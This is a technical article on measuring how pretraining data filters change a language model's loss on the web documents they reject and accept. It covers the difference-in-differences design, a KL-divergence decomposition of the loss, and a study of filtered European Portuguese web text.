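# Measuring what a language model learns from data filtering by its loss on rejected and accepted text

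## What the comparison measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next in a text. Developers train the model on existing text, adjusting it to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raw web pages contain a lot of boilerplate, advertising and gibberish, so developers filter the archive before training. Filtering determines which text the model learns to predict.

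One way to measure the effect of filtering is to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus. The experimenter then tests how well each model predicts new documents that the filter would keep and new documents that it would discard. The experiment needs both models because discarded documents are often harder for any model to predict.

### How developers filter web text

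Most filters are one of four kinds. Formatting rules discard text that isn't laid out like ordinary prose. For example, C4 leaves out lines that do not end in a punctuation mark and documents with fewer than five sentences, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). C4 is a widely used corpus that Google researchers built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Word blocklists discard every document that contains a listed word. C4 uses one of these too, a list of obscenities originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions.

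Perplexity thresholds discard documents that an existing language model predicts badly. For its legal models, *LegalOne* (2026) scored each sample with a general-purpose model of 4 billion parameters and discarded those with a perplexity above 30. Quality classifiers learn to distinguish a trusted reference set from ordinary web text, and their scores determine which documents stay. A typical example is the classifier from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for building training corpora. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's trusted set combines synthetic instructions and answers with top-scoring posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

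Filters differ widely in how much text they keep. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several to the same sample of Common Crawl. A rule requiring at least two common English words kept 50.4% of the tokens, an English-language filter kept 28.2%, and the full DataComp-LM pipeline kept 2.1%. The acceptance rate (Z) is the share of documents that a filter keeps, which can differ considerably from the share of tokens. Dodge and colleagues report that C4 retains 365 million of 1.1 billion English documents, about a third, but 156 billion of 1.4 trillion tokens, about a ninth.

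Filters also discard text that isn't junk. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents excluded by C4's blocklist and sorted them into topic clusters. Only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) scored web pages by perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, and found valid blog comments and specialist forums among the worst-scoring third. They chose not to delete anything based on the score because some of the worst-scoring text could still be useful.

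Developers usually apply several filters in sequence. The pipeline in *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), for example, runs a quality classifier, then a perplexity threshold, then near-duplicate removal. An experimenter has to decide which of these steps to measure, since "unfiltered" means only that the text hasn't yet gone through the step being measured. The least filtered public version of C4 has already gone through a language filter, so a comparison that starts from it would measure the effect of the later filters but not of the language filter.

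### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The basic measurement is the loss: the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token. For a text of T tokens t₁, …, t_T,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

With the natural logarithm, the sum is measured in nats, and a lower sum means the model predicted the text better. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token to which it assigned a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

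Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. A loss of 2.80 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of 16.4, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equal to that of a choice among about 16 equally likely tokens. The perplexity threshold of 30 in *LegalOne* corresponds to a loss of 3.40.

Both quantities depend on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, does its cutting. A model with longer tokens has fewer predictions to make, and each one is harder. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

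bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

*The Pile* (2021) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on its large mixed corpus. A loss of 2.80 nats per token is 2.80 ÷ 0.693 = 4.04 bits per token. On that corpus, this is 4.04 × 0.29335, or about 1.19 bits per byte.

Bits per byte only partly corrects for differences between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed it for models that had learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over all tokens. These models should all score the same, but on English web text the score was best for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse for smaller and larger ones. Giving both models the same tokenizer avoids the problem, and Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, also recommend fixing the vocabulary over converting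 scores later. Nats per token are then good enough for comparing two models on the same documents, but less good for comparing two sets of documents, because pages full of misspellings or product codes can break into more tokens per byte than clean prose does.

### Two models, two sets of documents

Model f is trained on the filtered corpus and model u on the unfiltered corpus. Accepted text (A) consists of held-out documents that the filter would keep, and rejected text (R) consists of held-out documents that it would discard. Evaluating both models on both sets gives four losses. The following numbers are illustrative, not measured results.

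| | Loss on accepted text (A) | Loss on rejected text (R) | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model (u) | 2.80 | 3.40 | 0.60 |
| Filtered model (f) | 2.75 | 3.65 | 0.90 |
| f minus u | −0.05 | +0.25 | 0.30 |

The raw gap is one model's loss on rejected text minus its loss on accepted text:

raw gap of f = L_f(R) − L_f(A) = 3.65 − 2.75 = 0.90

raw gap of u = L_u(R) − L_u(A) = 3.40 − 2.80 = 0.60

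The filter contrast is the difference between the two gaps, a quantity that statisticians know as a difference in differences:

filter contrast = [L_f(R) − L_f(A)] − [L_u(R) − L_u(A)] = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

The same four numbers also add up in another order:

filter contrast = [L_f(R) − L_u(R)] + [L_u(A) − L_f(A)] = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

The first bracketed term is how much filtering raised the model's loss on rejected text, and the second is how much it lowered the loss on accepted text.

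Two thirds of the filtered model's 0.90 gap reflects how hard the rejected documents are to predict, and would be there without any filter. The unfiltered model, which trained on plenty of such text, has a gap of 0.60. Someone who had only the filtered model might attribute the whole 0.90 to filtering. With a perplexity threshold, the rejected documents are hard to predict almost by construction. Every document that *LegalOne* discards has a loss above 3.40 under the scoring model, so other models will probably have high loss on most of those documents too.

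The raw gap can also understate the filter's effect. Suppose that a filter removes repetitive boilerplate, which is easy to predict, and that L_u(R) is 2.20 instead of 3.40. If filtering again raises the loss on rejected text by 0.25, then L_f(R) is 2.45 and the filtered model's raw gap is −0.30. The model predicts the rejected text better than the accepted text, but the contrast is still 0.30 because the filter has done as much damage as before.

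The rise in loss on rejected text and the fall in loss on accepted text are worth reporting separately, because a contrast of 0.30 could also come entirely from the fall, which would be an excellent result for the filter. The contrast cancels the difficulty that both models share, but it does not show which property of the rejected text the filtered model is missing. Separating quality from genre or topic takes further controls.

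The two models must also differ only in their data, and there are two reasonable ways to arrange this. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on an equal number of tokens from each version of a corpus, about 28 billion in the tests of filters. If a filter keeps a tenth of the tokens, a filtered model in this design sees 28 billion tokens of accepted text and an unfiltered one only 2.8 billion, so we should expect some gain on accepted text. Mohri and colleagues instead fixed the raw pool and let the filtered models repeat the text that remained after filtering. Both models then train on the same accepted documents, and the unfiltered model also trains on the rejected ones. The first design tests what to do with a limited training budget and the second what to do with a limited supply of text, and they can easily give different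 contrasts for the same filter.

Random variation between training runs also matters when the effects are a few hundredths of a nat, so a gain of 0.05 nats from a single pair of runs could be due to chance. To reduce this variation, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their dataset, with different random samples and initial weights, and averaged the benchmark scores.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a version of the four-measurement design. They removed medical content from a corpus, trained filtered and unfiltered models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and scored them on medical and non-medical articles. However, their filter selected by topic, and their test articles came from research archives rather than from the text the filter removed.

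### What "held out" requires

Held-out documents are documents that neither model trained on. The experimenter sets aside a random sample of the raw corpus before training and runs the filter on it. Documents that pass are the accepted text, and the others are the rejected text. The unfiltered model trains on all of the remaining corpus, while the filtered model trains only on the part that passes the filter. Public data is sufficient for this, since *DataComp-LM* provides an unfiltered pool of 200 billion web documents.

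Taking the rejected text from documents the filter removed during corpus preparation would be quicker, but it would overstate how much filtering raises loss on such text. The unfiltered model trained on those documents and may have memorized parts of them, so its loss on them would be too low.

Near-duplicates cause the same error, but it is harder to notice. The web is full of mirrors, templates and reposts; in the snapshots that Wenzek and colleagues processed, duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text. A near-copy of a rejected test document will usually fail the filter too, so only the unfiltered model trains on it. Near-copies of accepted documents distort the comparison less, because they are in both models' training corpora.

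The remedy is to delete anything from the training data that closely resembles a held-out document. Magnusson and colleagues deleted every training document that shared a paragraph of 13 or more tokens with their test data, though exact matching misses copies with small edits. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which compares hashed five-word sequences, to find documents within their corpus that were at least 75% similar. Experimenters cannot assume that a published corpus has already had its near-duplicates removed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that many remain in one popular pool of 24 trillion tokens.

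Deduplication should also come before the split into accepted and rejected text. If it is treated as part of the filter, the rejected set will include many extra copies of good pages. In an extreme case, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated 96 snapshots against one another and found that the 10% they kept from an old snapshot was of worse quality than the 90% they removed.

### Why benchmark accuracy does not answer the question

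Developers normally judge a filter by training small models that are identical except for their data and comparing their accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes this procedure with 11 tasks, which its developers selected because small models score above chance on them, improve steadily during training and vary little between runs. The procedure is a sensible way to choose a corpus for a model meant to do well on such tasks, but it gives very little information about discarded text because the tasks contain none.

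Filtering can raise benchmark accuracy while worsening perplexity on other text, as the corpus FineWeb-Edu shows. Penedo and colleagues made it by running a classifier for educational content over FineWeb, their general web corpus, and keeping 1.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on FineWeb. But the FineWeb model generally had lower perplexity on broad web text and on forums such as Reddit and 4chan. Those test sets are not the text the classifier rejected, so the result does not measure how much filtering raises loss on rejected text, but it suggests that filtering does raise it.

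Another reason is that a multiple-choice test typically compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers and picks the highest. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into three parts, which come from producing one of the listed options at all, choosing the right option among them, and spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part, so a filter could raise a model's loss on some kind of text considerably without changing which answer gets the highest probability.

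An ordinary validation loss does not measure how well a model predicts rejected text either. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that the held-out set used in training Olmo 3, a recent open model, contains 18,523 documents from C4, Wikipedia, books, academic papers and similar collections. Nearly all of these had already been filtered or curated. Measuring loss on rejected text requires keeping some of it, and few developers do so for this purpose.

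## How large the effect could be in theory

Filtering can raise a model's loss on rejected text in two ways. It lowers the probability the model assigns to such documents appearing, and it gives the model less training in predicting their contents. Probability theory puts the first effect at roughly 0.01 or 0.02 nats per token for documents of 1,000 tokens. A rise of several tenths of a nat per token would therefore have to come mostly from the second effect. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas, not measured or taken from published results.

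### Filtering selects on the text itself

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the unfiltered corpus, and let a(x) be the probability that the filter keeps it. The filtered corpus then has the distribution

p_f(x) = p(x) × a(x) / Z

where Z is the acceptance rate, the average of a(x) over raw documents. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one again. Under a yes-or-no rule, a(x) is 1 for accepted documents and 0 for rejected ones. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the output of a quality classifier with this formula, where a(x) is 1 for documents above a threshold.

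Statisticians call this problem sample selection bias. It is easier to handle when selection depends only on the inputs to a prediction and not on the answer. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) treats that case separately. For example, a model trained on a medical study that recruits few patients over 80 can still learn how symptoms relate to diagnoses, because nobody chose the patients by diagnosis. A text filter selects on inputs and answers together, since a language model's inputs are the earlier tokens and its answer is the next one. A blocklist, for instance, removes a document because of a word that the model would have had to predict. The correct probabilities for the next token therefore differ between the two corpora, even after identical opening words.

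Cortes and colleagues show that weighting each surviving example by Z/a(x) undoes the selection if every example had some chance of surviving. A yes-or-no filter violates that condition because the documents it rejects had no chance of surviving, and no weighting of the accepted documents can replace them. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) extends the theory to several biased samples, but together they must still cover everything the learner has to predict.

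Yes-or-no selection is also called truncation. *Efficient Learning of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* (2026) traces its study back at least to Daniel Bernoulli's 1760 analysis of smallpox treatments. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) defines a truncated distribution by the formula above, with a(x) equal to 0 or 1. Statisticians can sometimes reconstruct the missing part if they know the general form of the distribution. For example, if heights follow a bell curve and a sample includes only people over 180 cm, they can estimate the middle of the curve from the shape of the visible tail. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) credits Daskalakis, Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis with the first provably efficient method for bell curves in many dimensions. Their method requires knowing the truncation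 rule, and the paper describes the case of an unknown rule as still poorly understood.

Web text has no such simple form, and ordinary training fits the model to the filtered corpus rather than reconstructing what is missing. Anything the filtered model gets right about rejected text comes from similarities between rejected and accepted text.

### What a perfect learner gains and loses

A language model's probability for a whole document is the product of its probabilities for each token, including the marker that ends the document. The loss summed over the document is therefore minus the logarithm of that product. A perfect unfiltered learner gives every document its true probability p(x), and a perfect filtered learner gives it p_f(x). With a yes-or-no filter, an accepted document has p_f(x) = p(x)/Z, so the filtered learner's advantage is

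−ln p(x) − [−ln(p(x)/Z)] = ln(1/Z)

The advantage is the same for every accepted document, no matter how long or difficult it is. C4 keeps about a third of its English documents, so the advantage is 1.1 nats per document. A filter that keeps a tenth gives 2.3 nats, or 0.0023 nats per token in a 1,000-token document. Even a filter that keeps one document in a thousand gives only 6.9 nats.

A rejected document has p_f(x) = 0, so the perfect filtered learner's loss on it is infinite. Real language models never have infinite loss, because the last step of their calculation gives every token a probability above zero.

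On average, no model can beat the perfect unfiltered learner on accepted text by more than ln(1/Z) nats. But a filtered model can beat a real unfiltered model by much more. The illustrative gain of 0.05 nats per token in the previous section adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, more than twenty times the 2.3 nats available from selection when Z is 0.1. Such a gain is possible if the unfiltered model is far from perfect, for example because it used most of a fixed training budget on rejected text.

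### Splitting the loss on rejected text into two parts

The next step needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse one distribution predicts than the true one. For a true distribution P and a model's distribution Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

This is the average extra loss from using Q to predict documents drawn from P. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P can produce. *Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) gives a one-line proof that if P is Q restricted to some event, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the event's probability under Q. If the event is acceptance by the filter, this is again ln(1/Z).

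Now let q be the distribution of a real model, and let q(R) be the total probability that it gives to rejected documents. An experimenter can estimate q(R) by generating documents with the model and counting how many the filter rejects. In the raw corpus, the corresponding probability is 1 − Z. For a rejected document, both probabilities break down into the probability of getting any rejected document and the probability of getting this one among them:

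p(x) = (1 − Z) × p(x | R)

q(x) = q(R) × q(x | R)

Dividing the first line by the second, taking logarithms and averaging over rejected documents gives the model's excess loss over a perfect unfiltered learner:

average excess loss per rejected document = ln[(1 − Z)/q(R)] + KL(p(· | R) ‖ q(· | R))

The first term, the expectation part, depends only on the total probability the model gives to rejected documents. The second, the coverage part, measures how badly the model distributes that probability among them. The coverage part could be large even if the total is right, because the model might put that probability on text that is nothing like the rejected text that exists.

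The split is exact by the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) states for any set divided in two. The coverage part cannot be negative, so the expectation part is a lower bound on the excess loss. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lists an equivalent inequality among the basic properties of KL divergence.

An experiment compares two real models, however, so we need to apply the split to both and subtract:

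rise in loss per rejected document = ln[q_u(R)/q_f(R)] + (coverage part of f − coverage part of u)

If the unfiltered model gives rejected documents their true share, q_u(R) is 1 − Z and the first term is the same as before. The second term can be negative, because the filtered model may predict the contents of rejected documents better than the unfiltered model does. Nait Saada and colleagues call dataset A better "data-conditioned" than dataset B if training on A produces a lower loss on B than training on B does. They point out that this could not happen with perfect training, so any such advantage comes from imperfect optimization.

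### The numbers for a 1,000-token document

Suppose again that the filter keeps a tenth of documents, that each document has 1,000 tokens, and that filtering raised the loss on rejected text by 0.25 nats per token, or 250 nats per document. The table shows how much of this increase the expectation part could explain, assuming that the unfiltered model gives rejected documents their true share of 0.9.

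| q(R) in the filtered model | Expectation part, nats per document | Nats per token | Share of a 250-nat rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.0045 | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 9.1 | 0.0091 | 4% |
| One in a billion | 20.6 | 0.021 | 8% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 45.9 | 0.046 | 18% |

If q(R) is 0.0001, the coverage part accounts for 241 of the 250 nats. The expectation part could account for the whole rise only if q(R) were about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

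The third row comes from the rule of succession, which Laplace introduced in the 18th century for estimating the probability of events that have rarely or never happened. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule estimates the probability that it will occur next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2). A learner that has seen a billion accepted documents and no rejected ones would estimate about a one-in-a-billion chance that the next document is rejected text. If it is, the loss is ln(0.9 × 10⁹), or about 21 nats. A trillion documents would only increase the loss to 27.5 nats.

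The rule assumes that the learner knows only that both outcomes are possible. Language models don't keep such a count, so the estimate is only a rough guide to scale. There is also little reason to expect training to push q(R) that low. A filtered model with q(R) at 0.0001 is already within 0.0001 nats per document of the full 2.3-nat gain available on accepted text. Going from there to one in a billion would improve its training loss by about a ten-millionth of a nat per token, far too little to matter among everything else the model has to learn.

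Document length matters much more. If documents are 100 tokens long, a rise of 0.25 nats per token is only 25 nats per document, and an expectation part of 21 nats would account for most of it. Filters often discard very short pages, so experimenters should report the loss per document as well as per token, or at least give the document lengths.

### Where in a document each part should appear

The expectation part should usually appear near the beginning of a document, where the text first shows what kind of document it is. For a perfect filtered learner, the probability of the next token is

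p_f(next token | text so far) = p(next token | text so far) × (chance of passing the filter after this token) / (chance of passing before it)

Here the chance of passing is the chance that the finished document will satisfy the filter, given the text so far. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use the same formula to steer a model towards text with a chosen property, such as being non-toxic. They multiply the model's probability for each next token by the chance that the finished text will have the property. The earlier *FUDGE* (2021) trained a classifier to estimate that chance from unfinished text. These methods adjust the probabilities while the model generates text, but a perfect learner trained on filtered text would have the same probabilities.

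Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of documents and accepts a particular 1,000-token document. Before the first token, the document's chance of passing is 0.1. If the first 20 tokens look like the start of an encyclopedia article and raise that chance to 0.5, the filtered learner gains ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.6 nats on those tokens and 0.7 nats on the rest of the document. The gain on the opening is 0.08 nats per token, which is much easier to detect than the average of 0.0023 over the whole document.

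Similarly, before the first token of a rejected document, a filtered model with q(R) at 0.0001 assigns that probability to the document being one the filter would reject. The probability reaches 1 by the end, and the model incurs the expectation part along the way. Suppose that 30 tokens of garbled advertising raise the probability to 0.5, and would raise it to 1 for a perfect unfiltered learner. The filtered model has then incurred 8.4 of the 9.1 nats, and the other 970 tokens add only 0.7. The coverage part, by contrast, keeps accumulating wherever the contents are unfamiliar.

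An experimenter can therefore test the theory by measuring the loss on the first tokens separately. The difference between the two models should be large at first and then nearly disappear if the rise in loss comes from expectation, but persist to the end of the document if it comes from coverage.

Some filters reject a document for a reason that appears only late in the text. If the only listed word in a document is its 700th token, the penalty from a blocklist falls mostly on that token. C4's minimum of five sentences is a more extreme case. A page of three good sentences may look acceptable until it ends, so most of the penalty falls on the end-of-document marker, and an experimenter who doesn't score the marker will miss that part of the penalty.

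The coverage part can also shrink as a document goes on, because language models adapt to the text in their context. A model that has rarely seen a dialect may predict it better after several hundred tokens. A falling difference is therefore only weak evidence for the expectation part. A difference that is still large after 900 tokens is much better evidence that something other than the expectation part is responsible, unless the filter's reason for rejecting the document appears that late.

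### How real models can depart from the theory

In the calculation above, the model incurs the expectation part only once, because after enough garbled advertising it should predict more garbled advertising. A real model may not adjust its predictions this way and may incur a new penalty at every unusual token.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give an idealized picture of how this could happen. They treat a language model's prediction for each token as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which prevents an infinite loss when an unexpected token appears. Their example values are a weight of at least 0.8 on the true distribution and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If we take the filtered corpus as the true distribution, a token that never follows a given context in that corpus has a probability of at most about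 0.2/50,000, or four in a million, so its loss is at least about 12.4 nats. This is higher than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly, and some trained models do worse than uniform guessing on certain kinds of text.

If the unfiltered model gives the same token a probability of 1%, its loss there is 4.6 nats and the difference is 7.8. Only 32 such tokens in a 1,000-token document would raise its total loss by 250 nats. Hewitt and colleagues also show why the loss can stay high after the unusual token. They smoothed a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, and it generated nonsense as soon as it reached a word sequence it had not seen, because it had no useful estimates for what came next.

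The exact split assigns these repeated penalties to the coverage part. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a stray token at each step, and any stray token makes the filter reject the document. Then 63% of its 1,000-token documents would be rejected text, and the expectation part would be only ln(0.9/0.63), about 0.35 nats. Its loss on real rejected documents could still be enormous, because real spam differs from good prose by much more than a stray token. So a large coverage part does not prove that the model has learned nothing about the contents of rejected text. It may have learned something relevant from accepted text but fail to use it in an unfamiliar setting.

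Scoring a long document in separate windows can also repeat the penalty. If experimenters cut a document of 100,000 tokens into windows of 1,000 and score each window without the preceding text, the model has to recognize rejected text a hundred times. If developers mix the filtered web text with books, code or forum posts that never went through the filter, the mixture may include documents that the filter would reject. The filtered model then has a higher q(R), and possibly a smaller coverage part, than the theory would predict from the filter alone.

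### Soft filters and information outside the text

Not every filter uses a yes-or-no rule. Nait Saada and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers combined a quality classifier with Pareto-biased sampling, a random selection in which a low-scoring document still has some chance of staying. For such soft filters, a(x) lies between 0 and 1, and a perfect learner's loss on document x rises by

ln[Z/a(x)]

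When Z is 0.1, a document that had a 50% chance of being kept becomes easier to predict by 1.6 nats, and one that had a 0.1% chance becomes harder by 4.6 nats. The infinite loss disappears because the training data includes a few examples of every kind of document. The weights that Cortes and colleagues describe can also undo the selection now, but each kept document of the second kind would count a hundred times, so the result is sensitive to which ones were kept. Since one of two identical documents can be kept and the other rejected, it makes more sense to compare losses across ranges of a(x) than between accepted and rejected text.

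Other filters decide yes or no using information that the model never sees, such as a list of banned web addresses. The selection formula still applies if a(x) is the share of documents with text x that the filter keeps. If banned sites contained the same mix of text as other sites, a(x) would equal Z for every document and a perfect learner's loss would not change, however many sites were banned. In practice, banned sites tend to have their own topics and templates. If a filter keeps half of all documents but only a fifth of those with a certain text, the loss on that text rises by ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.9 nats per document.

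Whether deduplication keeps a document depends on the rest of the corpus. If the filter keeps one copy of each text, a(x) is 1 divided by the number of copies. If this removes half of all documents, a perfect learner's loss falls by 0.7 nats on a text that appeared once and rises by 1.6 nats on a text that appeared ten times. Any model has the same loss on a deleted copy as on the kept copy, which is another reason to deduplicate before splitting the corpus into accepted and rejected text.

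## Discarded documents in open-data pipelines: the European Portuguese web corpus

Developers of open corpora often publish how many documents each filter removed, but rarely how well a language model predicts those documents. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fine PT-PT Web* for a corpus of European Portuguese web text, using four existing models. All four models predicted the documents removed by two quality filters less well than the finished corpus, and those removed by a repetition filter better. None of the models had trained on the unfiltered text, so the experiment measures raw gaps, not the filter contrast.

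### The corpus and its filters

The text comes from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese Web Archive, which has saved Portuguese web pages since 1996. Vinagre and colleagues processed 411 terabytes of these pages. They dropped Brazilian and pornographic web addresses, extracted the text, and deleted very short or duplicated lines within each document. The documents then went through a language filter and three sets of formatting rules, two of which come from Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model:

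- The Gopher Repetition filter discards documents in which repeated word sequences make up too much of the text.
- The FineWeb Quality filter discards documents in which too many lines lack final punctuation, or which have too many line breaks for their number of words.
- The Gopher Quality filter discards documents that are too short or too long, that have too many bullet points or ellipses, or that contain fewer than two common Portuguese words.

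These rules and the language filter kept 731 million of 1.65 billion documents, or 44%. Deduplication and a quality classifier called EuroFilter reduced this to 24.6 million documents with 41 billion tokens.

Many of the discarded documents that Vinagre and colleagues print as examples are ordinary text from news sites. One lists songs and days of the week. Another is a death notice made up mostly of names, and a third announces the same band's concerts in Porto and Lisbon in two nearly identical sentences. The rules discard a whole document if it crosses any one threshold, so they also remove some good text, as Vinagre and colleagues acknowledge.

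Whether a document passes also depends on how well the extraction software has cleaned the page. In a test collection of news and government pages from 2015, deleting short and duplicated lines before filtering raised the number of documents that passed by 19%, from 9.19 million to 10.94 million. One short concert report, whose headline and text had appeared twice on the page, passed only because of this cleaning.

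### Scoring the discarded documents

Vinagre and colleagues took 10,000 of the documents that each heuristic filter had removed. They picked the worst cases by the measure that had caused the removal, such as the documents with the largest share of repeated word sequences, and kept the reasons for removal in their original proportions. For comparison, they drew 10,000 random documents from the pipeline's output. They deduplicated all of these sets before sampling.

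They then computed two scores for each document. One was bits per byte, and the other was top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is the actual next token. The four models were similar in size:

- AMALIA 9B, which specializes in European Portuguese and had trained on an early version of this corpus.
- EuroLLM 9B, a model for European languages on which AMALIA's developers built.
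- Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's multilingual model.
- OLMo 2 7B, an English-only model that served as a control.

Vinagre and colleagues chart the scores, and in the text they give the order of the samples but not the sizes of the differences. All four models had higher bits per byte on documents discarded by the FineWeb Quality and Gopher Quality filters than on the pipeline's output. Documents discarded by the Gopher Repetition filter had the lowest bits per byte and the highest accuracy of any sample, including the output. OLMo 2 had the worst scores on every sample, but the order of the samples was the same as for the other models.

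The raw gap is therefore positive for two of the filters and negative for the third. Pooling all the rejected documents could produce almost any average gap, depending on how many were repetitive.

The sampling makes these gaps larger than they would be for typical rejected text, because the 10,000 worst cases come from the far end of the distribution. The filters discarded roughly 8 million documents in the test collection alone, and many must have been close to a threshold, like the two sentences about concerts. For the repetition filter, choosing the most repetitive documents is nearly the same as choosing the most predictable ones. A random sample of rejected documents would probably give the same order with smaller differences, but nobody can tell from the worst cases how much smaller.

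### Why repetitive text has a low loss

A language model can copy from its context, so it gives a high probability to a passage that has already appeared there. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes another filtering pipeline, also links repetition to predictability. It lists "low-entropy n-gram patterns", which are word sequences with few likely continuations, among the things repetition filters detect.

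Suppose that a page contains the same 60-token notice four times. If a model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token on the first copy and 0.1 on each of the others, its average loss on the page is

(3.0 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.83 nats per token

This is far below the loss on good prose, though the notice itself is no easier to predict than prose. The numbers are illustrative. Copying also requires no knowledge of the language, so an English-only model can do comparatively well on repetitive Portuguese.

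Repetition also hides part of a filter's effect. If filtering raised the loss on the first of the four copies by 0.5 nats per token, the average for the page would rise by only 0.125. But a model that has rarely seen the same notice four times in a row may also be slower to predict the next copy. If its loss on the later copies rose from 0.1 to 0.3, that would add another 0.15 to the average. For a repetition filter, the rise on the later copies is more interesting because the filter removes repetitive text. An experimenter can measure this rise by scoring each copy separately.

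A perplexity threshold will let most repetitive pages through, so developers who want to remove them need a separate rule.

### Whether the order comes from the text or from training

Vinagre and colleagues conclude that the order reflects properties of the text itself, not any model's familiarity with Portuguese. Their main evidence is that OLMo 2, which has learned almost no Portuguese, ranks the samples in the same order as the other models. A model with so little Portuguese cannot have learned to predict one kind of Portuguese web page better than another.

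This argument is convincing for repetitive pages. If developers filter them out before training, the model should predict them somewhat worse. But these pages have the lowest loss of all, so their predictability must outweigh any effect of filtering.

The argument is weaker for the two quality filters. Developers first wrote the Gopher rules for English and still apply them to English corpora. A model that has seen few English song lists and few English pages without punctuation may predict such formats badly in any language. The four models could then agree because their developers used similar filters, and OLMo 2 would not control for that. Ruling this out would require a model trained on text that had never been filtered with such rules.

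Document length is another possible explanation, at least for the Gopher Quality sample. *FLUX* (2026) counts what each rule removed from part of a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 12.6 million documents that the Gopher Quality filter discarded, 9.0 million (71%) had too few words. These documents averaged 52 tokens each and made up only 8% of the discarded tokens.

If the proportions in the Portuguese archive are similar, then around 7,000 of the 10,000 documents in the Gopher Quality sample were rejected for being short, and worst-case sampling would have picked the shortest. The beginning of any text is hard to predict because the model has little context, and a document of a dozen words ends before the model has much more. Part of the higher bits per byte would then reflect length, regardless of the quality of the writing. Cutting the output documents to the same lengths as the rejected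 ones and scoring only those openings would show how large that part is.

The results for EuroLLM also suggest that the Gopher Quality sample is not much harder than good text. Vinagre and colleagues write that EuroLLM's bits per byte on the output is "comparable to or lower than" its score on that sample, but they also say the sample is systematically harder for all four models. These statements can both be true if EuroLLM does only slightly worse on the sample than on the output, which would be a modest result for 10,000 documents selected as the filter's worst cases.

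### AMALIA and EuroLLM as an approximate pair

In this experiment, AMALIA and EuroLLM, the model it was built on, come closest to a filtered and an unfiltered model. AMALIA scores markedly better on the output sample, which Vinagre and colleagues attribute to its training on text from the archive. If AMALIA stands in for the filtered model and EuroLLM for the unfiltered one, AMALIA's lower loss on accepted text raises the filter contrast.

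The comparison has several faults, the first being that EuroLLM was itself trained on filtered text. For its Portuguese web text, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025, *EuroLLM-9B*) combined several existing web corpora, deduplicated them, and applied a perplexity filter and formatting rules. They discarded documents of fewer than 200 characters, and paragraphs with too many symbols or too many words without letters. These rules overlap with the Gopher Quality filter. For the last two of three training phases, they also selected web text with EuroFilter. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the report on a larger successor, they used quality scores for the 9-billion-parameter model only in those two phases.

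EuroLLM was thus itself trained on filtered web text, yet its gap on the Gopher Quality sample appears small. Strict filtering seems not to have made the worst rejected documents much harder for it to predict than the pipeline's output. But EuroLLM also trained on large collections of translated sentence pairs, which are short, and on computer code, which is full of symbols and short lines. It may have learned to predict short or oddly formatted text from these sources, even though the web filters removed such text.

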